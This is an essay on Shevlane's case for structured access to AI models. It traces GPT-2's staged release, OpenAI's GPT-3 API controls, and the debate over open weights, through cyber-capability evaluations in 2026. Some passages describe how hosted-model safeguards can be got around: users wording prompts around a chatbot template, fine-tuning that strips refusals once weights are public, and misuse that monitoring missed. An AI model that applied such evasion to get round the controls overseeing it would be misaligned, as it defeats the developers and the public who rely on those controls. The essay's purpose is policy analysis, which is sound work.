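# Toby Shevlane's "Structured Access" and the lesson of GPT-2's staged release

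## GPT-2's staged release in 2019 and what it achieved

Structured access means letting people use an AI model through an interface that the developer controls, without giving them a copy. Toby Shevlane, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford, argued for it in a 2022 book chapter. The main source for the history behind the idea is his thesis of the same year, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews he conducted with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. Most of the interviewees appear under pseudonyms, and Shevlane warns that the researchers who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk than their colleagues. The history begins with GPT-2, a language model that the AI company OpenAI released in four stages during 2019.

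GPT-2 is a neural network that learned to predict the next word of a text from 40 gigabytes of writing on the internet. It stores what it learned in its weights (or parameters), a very long list of numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples and takes much less computing than the original training. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then use it to generate new reviews with a given star rating.

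AI researchers in 2019 generally expected one another to open-source their models, which meant uploading code and weights to a public site such as GitHub alongside the paper. This expectation was a publication norm, a shared idea about when and how to publish research, code and models. Openness lets other scientists check a result and build on it, but the norm included no particular step for considering whether a model could do harm. A model whose weights anyone may download is now usually called open-weight, whether or not its training code and data are also public. A developer can instead keep the weights and offer an application programming interface (API), through which other people's programs send inputs to the model on the developer's servers and receive its outputs. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020, but with GPT-2 it was still working out how to publish weights safely.

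### The release

OpenAI's staff had been trying out GPT-2 internally through 2018. A senior member whom Shevlane calls Cameron remembered colleagues saying "don't release this before the midterms", the US elections of that November. Cameron also remembered sitting in an airport a month or two later, generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. One reason Cameron gave for the staged release had little to do with GPT-2's own dangers. Cameron thought progress was fast, and that publication norms would not be ready when the matter became serious unless they started to change while it still looked like a joke. OpenAI was also in some hurry because it wanted to frame the subject before somebody else did. In January 2019 a Google blog post had listed the generation of "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system.

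OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and released the smallest of its four versions, with some code for generating text. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the training data, the training code and the larger models because people might use them "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and fake posts on social media. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and hoped that other laboratories would treat it as a case study. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but it wanted to keep their number small at first and give the field time for discussion.

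The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in this announcement or in OpenAI's follow-ups of August and November. It seems to come from the press coverage, and it makes a trial that OpenAI hedged heavily sound like a firm conclusion. A Slate article from February 2019 was still circulating in April 2026, when the forum user surprisetalk (2026) linked to it under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. According to The Next Web, coverage immediately focused on the decision to withhold the model, and few outlets covered the research itself.

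OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May 2019, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to assess the effects.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | A six-month report and a model contract for sharing with partners |
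| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text generated by GPT-2 |

(OpenAI's earlier posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.) MIT Technology Review pointed out that the February model was only 8% of the size of the full one. Before each release, OpenAI weighed how easily people could generate coherent text with the next size, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the sizes already out. Shevlane reads this as an attempt to escape a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, in which people learn what a technology does to society only once it has spread too far to take back. Staging would speed up the learning and slow the spread.

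### The replications

All of this depended on nobody else publishing an equivalent model first. The first test came in late May, when a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a GPT-2-style model built to write fake news. A user supplied a headline and a web address, and Grover wrote the article. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team also trained detectors to recognise Grover's output.

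They kept the largest generators off the public internet, but published the training code and sent the weights to researchers who asked by email, after what the lead author, Rowan Zellers, described to Shevlane as a Google search of the person's name. In September they published the largest model too, reasoning that similar ones were by then available. They had built their own model partly because of OpenAI's caution. When they asked for access to GPT-2, OpenAI offered a demonstration version of one of the middle sizes, without the weights or control over how the model picked its words, and they concluded that they could not do their research on those terms.

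In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, and reckoned that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need". Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on the safety of superintelligent AI. The researcher said that the direct harm from GPT-2 would probably be small, but that the staged release was an early attempt to make caution normal before far more dangerous systems arrived. This persuaded Leahy at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break that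 norm. His restraint may have made little practical difference, since his model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores fell mostly between those of OpenAI's two largest GPT-2 models. They had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that gave users more control over the style and content of the text. A user could, for example, ask for prose in the style of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. Salesforce asked people not to use the model for violence or hatred, but conceded in its paper that the request was not legally binding.

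Estimates of the cost of training the largest GPT-2 vary widely. Shevlane puts the computing at $25,000 to $50,000, while Salesforce researchers put it at $250,000. Leahy valued the computing behind his attempt at about $43,000. The Brown students used $500,000 worth, but they trained ten models, found that the first was the best, and thought that a patient person could do it for under $10,000. Google's cloud division gave Leahy and the students their computing for free, and it also helped the Grover and CTRL teams. Gokaslan attributed this to commercial interest, saying that for a while such models were much easier to train on Google's own chips than on NVIDIA's, and that every published replication advertised this. Google asked the students to release their model quietly.

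Several companies did hold back. Hugging Face, which was otherwise committed to open-source AI, trained its own version and promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs considered the danger of fake news overstated, but published only a 345-million-parameter model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. NVIDIA trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. Cameron attributed this to a fear of bad press. So companies that did not share OpenAI's view of the risk still followed the norm, out of courtesy and concern for their reputation. Shevlane thinks their structure helped, because companies review papers before publication and employ lawyers, policy staff and press officers, whereas a university has little power to stop a student from uploading a file.

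### What OpenAI found

In its August report, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. It also reported results from Cornell University, one of four research partners with access to the unreleased model. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% partly reflects human selection.

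Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. A usable detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, and existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. At 95% accuracy, about five of every six accusations would be false if one post in a hundred were machine-written. Out of 10,000 posts, a detector that caught 95% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 95 correctly and 495 by mistake.

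By November, Cornell had measured the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small final increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A weakness in this reasoning is that many small increases can add up to a large one, even if each looks harmless compared with the one before. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism or anarchism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own.

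OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" outside the laboratory, only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and it could not monitor what people did with a model on their own machines. The finding has fueled debate ever since about whether OpenAI was too cautious. When OpenAI itself seemed to take that view in 2025, Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, objected publicly. In posts reported by Fortune (2025), he wrote that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He conceded that immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but said no one could responsibly have counted on that in February 2019.

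### The objections

Much of the early anger was about publicity. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, and researchers complained that reporters had tried the large model before they had. OpenAI was also changing from a non-profit into a business that needed capital, so many suspected hype. Its staff answered that AI researchers could not deal with misuse on their own and that governments and the public needed warning. OpenAI may still have had a commercial motive, but Shevlane adds that a powerful new capability is grounds for both credit and alarm, which makes it almost impossible for a laboratory to warn about its own model without appearing to boast.

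Other critics thought nothing in GPT-2 was new enough to withhold. One mocked its small improvement on a standard test of word prediction, from the previous record of 18.3 to 17.48 (lower is better), with the remark "So it's dangerous now." GPT-2 improved far more on another test, LAMBADA, where the same measure fell from 99 to 8.6. Shevlane grants that the methods were familiar but holds that the quality of the generated text was new. He also accepts that AI advances through many small papers and that it is hard to say which of them crosses a line. A related objection was that Photoshop had already made forgery possible. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

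The best-supported objection to delay was that others would quickly replicate the model, making delay futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, gave two answers. First, every laboratory can argue that another will publish soon, so a researcher should ask which decision the whole field ought to adopt. Second, attackers differ in skill. A state may well be able to train its own model, but publication most helps those who can use a model but could not have built one. These are good reasons for having a norm, but they do not show that OpenAI's delay kept the technology from anyone once CTRL was online.

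Zellers worried instead that withholding a model was itself dangerous, because defenders need the model to learn how to detect its output. Salesforce made much the same argument and explicitly compared the situation to information security. Shevlane and Dafoe disputed the comparison, which OpenAI had invited by calling its own policy "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Publishing a software flaw often does help defenders, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

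Misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits, which can't be patched as software can. In the paper's example, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and they would find it hard to stop. Detection helps less than one might expect, because an attacker can train a model to evade the detector, and somebody would have to run the detector on everyone's calls or posts. From this Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. They base this on a comparison of fields rather than on measurement, and they leave out the benefits of openness unrelated to security. Zellers conceded to Shevlane that detectors were not the whole answer, and Shevlane came to think that OpenAI had given too few outsiders access and that the refusals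 had helped to produce the replications.

### A partial success

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. This estimate concerns availability, and because OpenAI found so little misuse in 2019, we can't infer from it how much harm the delay prevented. The clearer gain was in the behaviour of a handful of companies, which waited for OpenAI although they had no obligation to.

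The episode also exposed two weaknesses in staged release. Other people could rebuild the model cheaply, and OpenAI needed cooperation from outsiders, including students with a sponsor. The cost of rebuilding it has kept falling. By 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost about $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024).

The other weakness, which would have remained even if nobody had copied GPT-2, was that a developer cannot recall a published model. If the 355-million version had proved very useful to spammers, OpenAI could have cancelled the next stage, but the copies already on people's computers would have stayed there. A leak can also cut the stages short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI began in 2022 by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked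 after 12 days. A member of OpenAI's policy team, called Robin in the thesis, said that a laboratory that spends millions on training a model and then uploads the weights has given away its only opportunity to shape how people use it.

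## From GPT-2 to the GPT-3 API: the argument of "Structured Access"

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) mentions GPT-2 only in passing, and he does not count its staged release as structured access. Structured access, as he defines it, has to limit what people can do with a model and also keep them from altering or copying it. Model size was too crude a control, because the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at nearly everything, not just at writing fake news. OpenAI had also done nothing to stop people from modifying the versions it published. Shevlane calls the staged release selective disclosure, which means managing risk by publishing some information about a model and withholding the rest. His main example of structured access is the API through which OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, from June 2020.

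Shevlane wrote the chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, posted it as a preprint in January 2022, and revised it that April. He joined the AI laboratory DeepMind the same month, and he disclosed the job in his thesis as a conflict of interest.

### How OpenAI controlled GPT-3

GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but over 100 times as many parameters, 175 billion in total. People could often get it to do a new task without fine-tuning by putting a description of the task and a few examples in the prompt (the text a user gives the model to continue). Prompted this way, it answered trivia questions, translated from French and German, and wrote fake news articles that readers generally could not tell from real ones.

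OpenAI's researchers tried not to draw attention to GPT-3. Cameron told Shevlane that they delayed publication and put out "just a really big, dull paper" in May 2020, without a blog post. The API undid that effort within weeks because early users posted their results online. Searches for GPT-3 peaked in late July.

The API had started around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own staff, who found they learned more about a model when more people could play with it. They soon saw that it might sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron said showing that OpenAI could make money would be good for its relationship with Microsoft. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would pay for its research, few smaller companies could have run such a large model anyway, and OpenAI could respond more easily if people misused the model.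 In September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

Robin, of the policy team, saw the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2". Shevlane does not claim the whole company saw it that way. He allows that the API may have been mainly a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus, and points out that a company needs to control access for either purpose.

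At first, people who wanted to use GPT-3 joined a waiting list. Developers who wanted to build it into a product also had to pass a review before launch, in which OpenAI asked who would use the product, how open-ended it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. OpenAI generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords from a passage, forbade spam, and judged more doubtful uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Sometimes its staff asked for a log-in and tried to misuse the finished product. They also ran software that scanned the text going through the API, including a classifier for political content, since somebody might use GPT-3 to write election propaganda. Quotas made it harder for a customer to copy the model by distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

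In April 2021 OpenAI unexpectedly found through this monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were using the game to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter, and players then complained that it flagged phrases like "8-year-old laptop". The filter was clumsy, but if the game had run on a downloaded copy of the model, OpenAI would probably not have discovered the stories, and it could not have insisted on a filter.

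### The cost of copying GPT-3

These controls would have helped little if people could have downloaded an equivalent model, as they could within months of GPT-2's release. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an open-weight model of the same size. Shevlane attributes this mainly to the amount of computing needed to train one, and calls the resulting protection a "compute moat".

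Connor Leahy, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as an undergraduate and then kept his model private, tried to replicate GPT-3. He had come to think that researchers needed its weights, because future versions could be very dangerous and nobody understood how such models worked inside. He had built his GPT-2 alone, and that model generally fitted on a single processor. GPT-3 was far too big for one processor, and splitting it across many machines took a team of engineers. His group, EleutherAI, found the engineers, but Google could not lend them enough computing power, and by December 2020 they were ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered them hardware in return for help testing it. A worldwide chip shortage delayed that plan. In February 2022, EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

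GPT-3's size also made the API convenient. Leahy estimated that running a model that large took hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so for most people a paid API was more accessible than a free download.

The moat was never going to last. Cameron called it "tiny" and gave it "a year, at best". Structured access did not require OpenAI to be the only company with such a model, as long as the others controlled access too. AI21 Labs and a Canadian company, Cohere, sold access to similar models under similar rules. AI21's lawyers had evidently read OpenAI's documents, because the company's own name in its terms of use often linked to OpenAI's charter. But a single well-funded developer could undo this control by publishing the weights of a similar model.

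The API also protected only the model. The GPT-3 paper had shown everyone how much making a language model bigger could improve it, and Leahy thought that "99.9% of the damage" came with publication. Shevlane accepts that OpenAI had close control over the model but no control over the ideas behind it.

### The argument for keeping the model and lending its use

Shevlane starts with what he calls use controls, the ways a developer can restrict what people do with a model. A developer that does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical texts from the training data, which would be a software-level control. Or it could leave the model unchanged, ask customers what they want it for and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients, which would be a procedural control. One advantage of procedural controls is that people with harmless uses can still draw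 on the model's medical knowledge.

Neither kind of use control lasts if people can change or rebuild the model. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on medical texts and restore the ability the developer left out. Someone who has the training code and data can rebuild the model without the restriction and give it to people the developer would have refused. Use controls therefore depend on modification and reproduction controls, Shevlane's term for measures that stop people from altering or rebuilding a model to escape its restrictions. The simplest measures are keeping the weights and training code private and protecting them from theft.

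Shevlane thinks that when developers publish only part of the information about a model, there is "no sweet spot" at which people know enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers modeled on GPT-2 in 2019. Because they were worried about offensive replies, they published the model without the code that produces text. People who could not replace this code could not use the chatbot even for harmless purposes, while those who found a substitute online could use all of it, including to produce offensive replies. Shevlane grants that people determined enough to look for a substitute may have been more responsible than average, but he considers this a very imprecise way of choosing users.

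Partial publication can still reduce harm, since a weaker model is presumably less useful to a propagandist, but the part a developer holds back does not match the harmful uses. Medical records can be separated this way, because an analyst can learn about a population without seeing any patient's file. But writing a persuasive letter to a charity's donors takes the same ability as writing a fraudulent one, so a developer cannot remove one from the weights and leave the other.

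A developer also cannot recall what it has published or stop people from passing it on, and this was true of GPT-2. In the thesis, Shevlane considers an apparent exception, Amazon's removal of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles after it realised that it had no right to sell them. Amazon could do this only because its own software ran on the devices, and even then a customer could have saved a copy elsewhere.

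Hosting avoids these difficulties because a model is a tool as well as a piece of information. People can use the tool remotely without receiving the information, and the developer can limit what they do with it or withdraw their access. Shevlane concedes that some models have to run on the user's own hardware, as in a self-driving car that cannot rely on an internet connection, and that technical protections for such copies exist. But the developer then cannot directly see what people do with the model and has less power to stop them.

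Because OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, it could approve or refuse individual applications instead of deciding whether the whole model was safe to release. Its guidelines covered many uses that it had not raised as problems with GPT-2, such as medical diagnosis, extracting personal information from data and classifying tweets by political sentiment, though GPT-2 could probably have done many of the same things. Shevlane suspects that developers mostly discuss the risks they have some way to control. The API also let OpenAI offer the largest model immediately and change the rules as it learned, which staged release had not allowed.

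A developer's ability to separate good uses from bad depends on how well it can describe them. Cameron did not mind if Shevlane showed GPT-3 to friends or quoted it in a paper, but would object if somebody put it on a screen at a public talk in London and asked it about Muhammad. Cameron found it very hard to write legal terms that allowed the earlier uses and forbade the last.

### A chatbot that answers only mathematics questions

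OpenAI discouraged developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but its documentation suggested that the company would probably accept one that answered only questions about mathematics. Shevlane uses this case to show how several controls can work together. GPT-3 will try to answer questions on almost anything, so the application has to restrict it to mathematics. The application adds each user's question to the end of a fixed template and sends the whole text to the API. The template contains three sample questions with answers. Two ask for the terms for the long side of a triangle and a whole number, and the template gives both terms. The third asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and the sample answer is an apology that the chatbot only deals with mathematics. The developer hopes that GPT-3 will continue the pattern, answering the user's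 question if it is mathematical and declining otherwise.

The template may fail, because it gives GPT-3 only three examples and a user may find a wording that gets around it. But OpenAI can also enforce the restriction by reviewing the chatbot before launch and watching for prompts that depart from what the developer promised.

Shevlane analyzes only the hosted version. If GPT-3 were not hosted, the chatbot's developer would download the model's weights and run them on its own machines.

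| Control | GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers | GPT-3 on the chatbot developer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Review before launch | OpenAI can refuse or ask for changes | The developer can launch without asking |
| Template of sample questions | OpenAI can check that every request includes it | The developer can delete it unseen |
| Training the model to refuse other subjects | The developer can retrain only as far as OpenAI permits | The developer can fine-tune the refusals away |
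| Monitoring and quotas | Apply to every request | OpenAI sees no requests |
| Withdrawal of access | OpenAI closes the account | The copy keeps working, unless a time-limited licence key holds |

The chatbot's users may notice no difference, because they still see a box that takes questions about mathematics. But the restriction now depends entirely on the chatbot's developer, who can remove it in a minute. Shevlane leaves legal licences out of his argument. A licence would still apply after the move, but OpenAI would have trouble enforcing it against somebody whose use it cannot observe.

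### Monitoring and the loosening of OpenAI's rules

Much of the case for hosting therefore depends on monitoring. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the chapter for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Shevlane said that a developer could enforce its rules by watching how people used the model and cutting off those who broke them. On an online forum, one reader of the summary objected that thorough monitoring could take a lot of labour, and that people with a forbidden purpose have every reason to hide it. The reply was that software could do much of the work, but that queries and outputs would not always reveal misuse.

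Experience with GPT-3 supports both the objection and the reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021, and more than 300 applications were using it. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would read 120,000 words, so OpenAI would have needed about 37,500 readers to read all of it and had to rely on software instead.

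In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer. He had no access of his own, so a doctoral student ran his prompts for him. For two weeks he posted about one self-help article a day, with very little editing, and one of them reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Software did not catch him, OpenAI did not intervene, and he stopped when he chose to. Porr told Shevlane that nothing in the text of such an article shows that somebody is going to publish it without saying that a machine wrote it. Better classifiers of the text OpenAI could see would therefore not have helped.

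OpenAI nevertheless came to depend increasingly on monitoring. In March 2021 it still said that it reviewed all applications. On 18 November it dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, which OpenAI (2021) credited to its progress with safeguards. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still could not sign up, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). OpenAI also kept its ban on political, sexually explicit and hateful content, though IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* could not establish how it planned to enforce the ban. From 25 October 2022, developers who complied with the rules no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage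 policies*. OpenAI would instead look for violations by "a combination of automated and manual methods".

About three weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that would talk about almost anything. In *The Playground is Open*, Winters (2022) called its possible applications "nearly endless" and wrote that people had quickly shown both its promise and its perils. OpenAI had warned in 2020 that open-ended applications were "especially susceptible to misuse". Some outside developers had thought OpenAI's restrictions excessive. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one of them attributed the ban on "non-platonic" responses to fear of bad publicity. A reason for caution appears in the same thread, which describes a test chatbot that gave good advice about places to visit in Hawaii and then denied that a racist word was racist.

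ChatGPT was still structured access in Shevlane's sense, because OpenAI kept the weights, could see what people typed and could change the rules again. Part of OpenAI's earlier worry was that an outside developer's open-ended chatbot would give people a way around its controls, which did not apply to its own chatbot. OpenAI had said from the start that it planned to permit more uses as it gained experience. By early 2022 it had also fine-tuned GPT-3 to give less toxic and more truthful answers, and such improvements can reasonably replace some checks on users.

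Still, the loosening shows a weakness in the argument. Shevlane values hosting partly because the developer can tighten the rules when it discovers a harm, but the developer can relax them just as easily, and its commercial incentives mostly favour doing so. Allowing new uses attracts customers, while a new prohibition upsets those who have already built products, which Shevlane himself mentions as a reason OpenAI might avoid one. OpenAI decided for itself, in 2021 and again in 2022, that its safeguards were good enough. An API is much better evidence that a developer can control how people use its model than that it will continue to.

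Shevlane did not want to leave these decisions to developers permanently. He proposed a "GitHub for structured access", a central service that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities. He meant it mainly for university groups and companies that could not build such a system themselves. A company with its own servers and a profitable API would have little reason to join, so his other suggestion, that governments set standards for access, matters more for OpenAI. He expected hosting to make such standards easier to enforce, because a regulator could deal with one provider that sees thousands of applications instead of searching the whole market for them.

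## Open-weight models and the objection that hosted access concentrates power

Public standards were also Shevlane's main answer to the criticism that structured access gives developers too much power. People use language models for medicine, law, programming and politics, so a company that decides who may use its model, and for what, makes rules for a very large number of people who did not choose the company and often have nobody to appeal to. The company also has money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models, and an outsider can't easily tell how far such a rule is meant to protect safety or the business. Monitoring makes the relationship more unequal still, because a developer has to look at what its customers type to detect misuse.

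### Shevlane's replies

Shevlane replies first that access rules can be part of public regulation. Governments forbid shops from selling alcohol to children, and shopkeepers enforce the rule. In the same way, a government could tell developers which capabilities to offer to whom, and could require them to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. Independent civil society bodies could set the standards instead.

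This shows that hosting is compatible with public control, but developers hold the power until somebody regulates them, and a government answers only to its own citizens. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the suspension was worldwide and raised doubts about the reliability of American AI. A company in Asia that had built its product on Fable 5 had no say in the US government's decision.

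Shevlane also denies that open release spreads power. He borrows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom to do something and a power over what other people may do. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no say over how anyone else uses it. If democracy means deciding together how to use a technology, open release can work against it, because a collective decision is hard to enforce on people who already have copies.

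Many advocates of openness, however, want control over their own affairs, which does not require a say over strangers. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes open-weight models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that the people doing the work know what AI should do and should be able to shape their models directly. Open weights also let them inspect and revise the assumptions that the developer trained in. Hohfeld's term for the position they want is "immunity", which a person has when somebody else lacks the power to change their legal situation. In practice, whoever holds the weights is immune from the developer's decision to raise the price, alter the model or close the account. To a hospital that relies on a foreign model, this immunity may matter more than a vote on general policy, but Shevlane's reply leaves it out.

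Shevlane's last reply is that wide availability may mostly help people who are already powerful. If everyone can buy handcuffs, the police still gain the most, because the law permits them to make arrests. Likewise, an employee can't use a workplace surveillance system to monitor their boss. Structured access could even restrain the powerful, for example by denying a model to a government that wants it for political repression.

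Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was then the best-known publisher of open-weight models, accepted part of this argument but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he wrote that openness would stop power from concentrating in a small number of companies. He also expected that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check. Zuckerberg also had commercial reasons to favor openness, since Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's models.

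The handcuffs analogy works best for tools that need legal authority or a large store of data, and less well for a model that writes software or explains a contract, which a small firm can use without anyone's permission. The analogy is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for control. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that publication most helps people who can use a model but could not have built one, and these are usually the weaker actors. Both claims can be true of different uses, and Shevlane himself says that wider availability has no simple relationship to a more equal society. But a model that lets a small criminal group attack a large company is worrying because it spreads power.

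### The debate over open weights after 2022

The chapter gave people who were worried about open release an alternative to secrecy. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models of the near future might be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. They looked for other ways developers could provide the benefits people expect from openness, such as outside scrutiny, faster innovation and a wider distribution of influence. Their suggestions included structured access, staged release and public involvement in developers' decisions. Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, later said that preventing a mass concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

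*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, counts it as a benefit of open models that more people get to decide what a model may acceptably do. This is a positive version of the objection that hosted access concentrates power. The paper assesses the dangers of open models by their marginal risk, meaning what they add to the harm people can already do with search engines and other existing tools, and how well existing defences would cope with the addition. Critics of OpenAI had raised a rough version of this question in 2019, when they said that Photoshop had already made forgery possible. Kapoor and colleagues found that for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, existing research did not yet show how large the marginal risk was.

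That was a fair description of the evidence in early 2024, but by 2026 the evidence on cyberattacks had changed a great deal. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) without human guidance. Anthropic did not publish the weights. Whether that kept the ability from other people depended on how soon somebody else published a comparable model.

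### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

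AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. Eighteen suited somebody with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. In the second kind, the model had to attack a simulated network from start to finish. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model attempted it ten times.

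| Open-weight model | Closest match on the short tasks | Progress through "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The institute trusts the short tasks more than the networks, because it has many short tasks and only a few networks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar result with its own tests, judging GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity and significantly less capable than the strongest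 closed American models.

Shevlane estimates that OpenAI also achieved a delay of four to seven months with GPT-2. The match is a coincidence, but in both cases withholding the weights only gained time. AISI describes the gap as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Its usefulness depends on how quickly they can find and repair flaws in their systems. Price matters too, since one full run at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

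### GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. CAISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

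According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai let only selected security partners use the model for two weeks, then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. This was structured access followed by open release. OpenAI had taken nearly nine months to release GPT-2 in full, though it was a far weaker model. In two weeks, Z.ai could learn something from a few partners, but the owners of vulnerable software would hardly have time to fix it.

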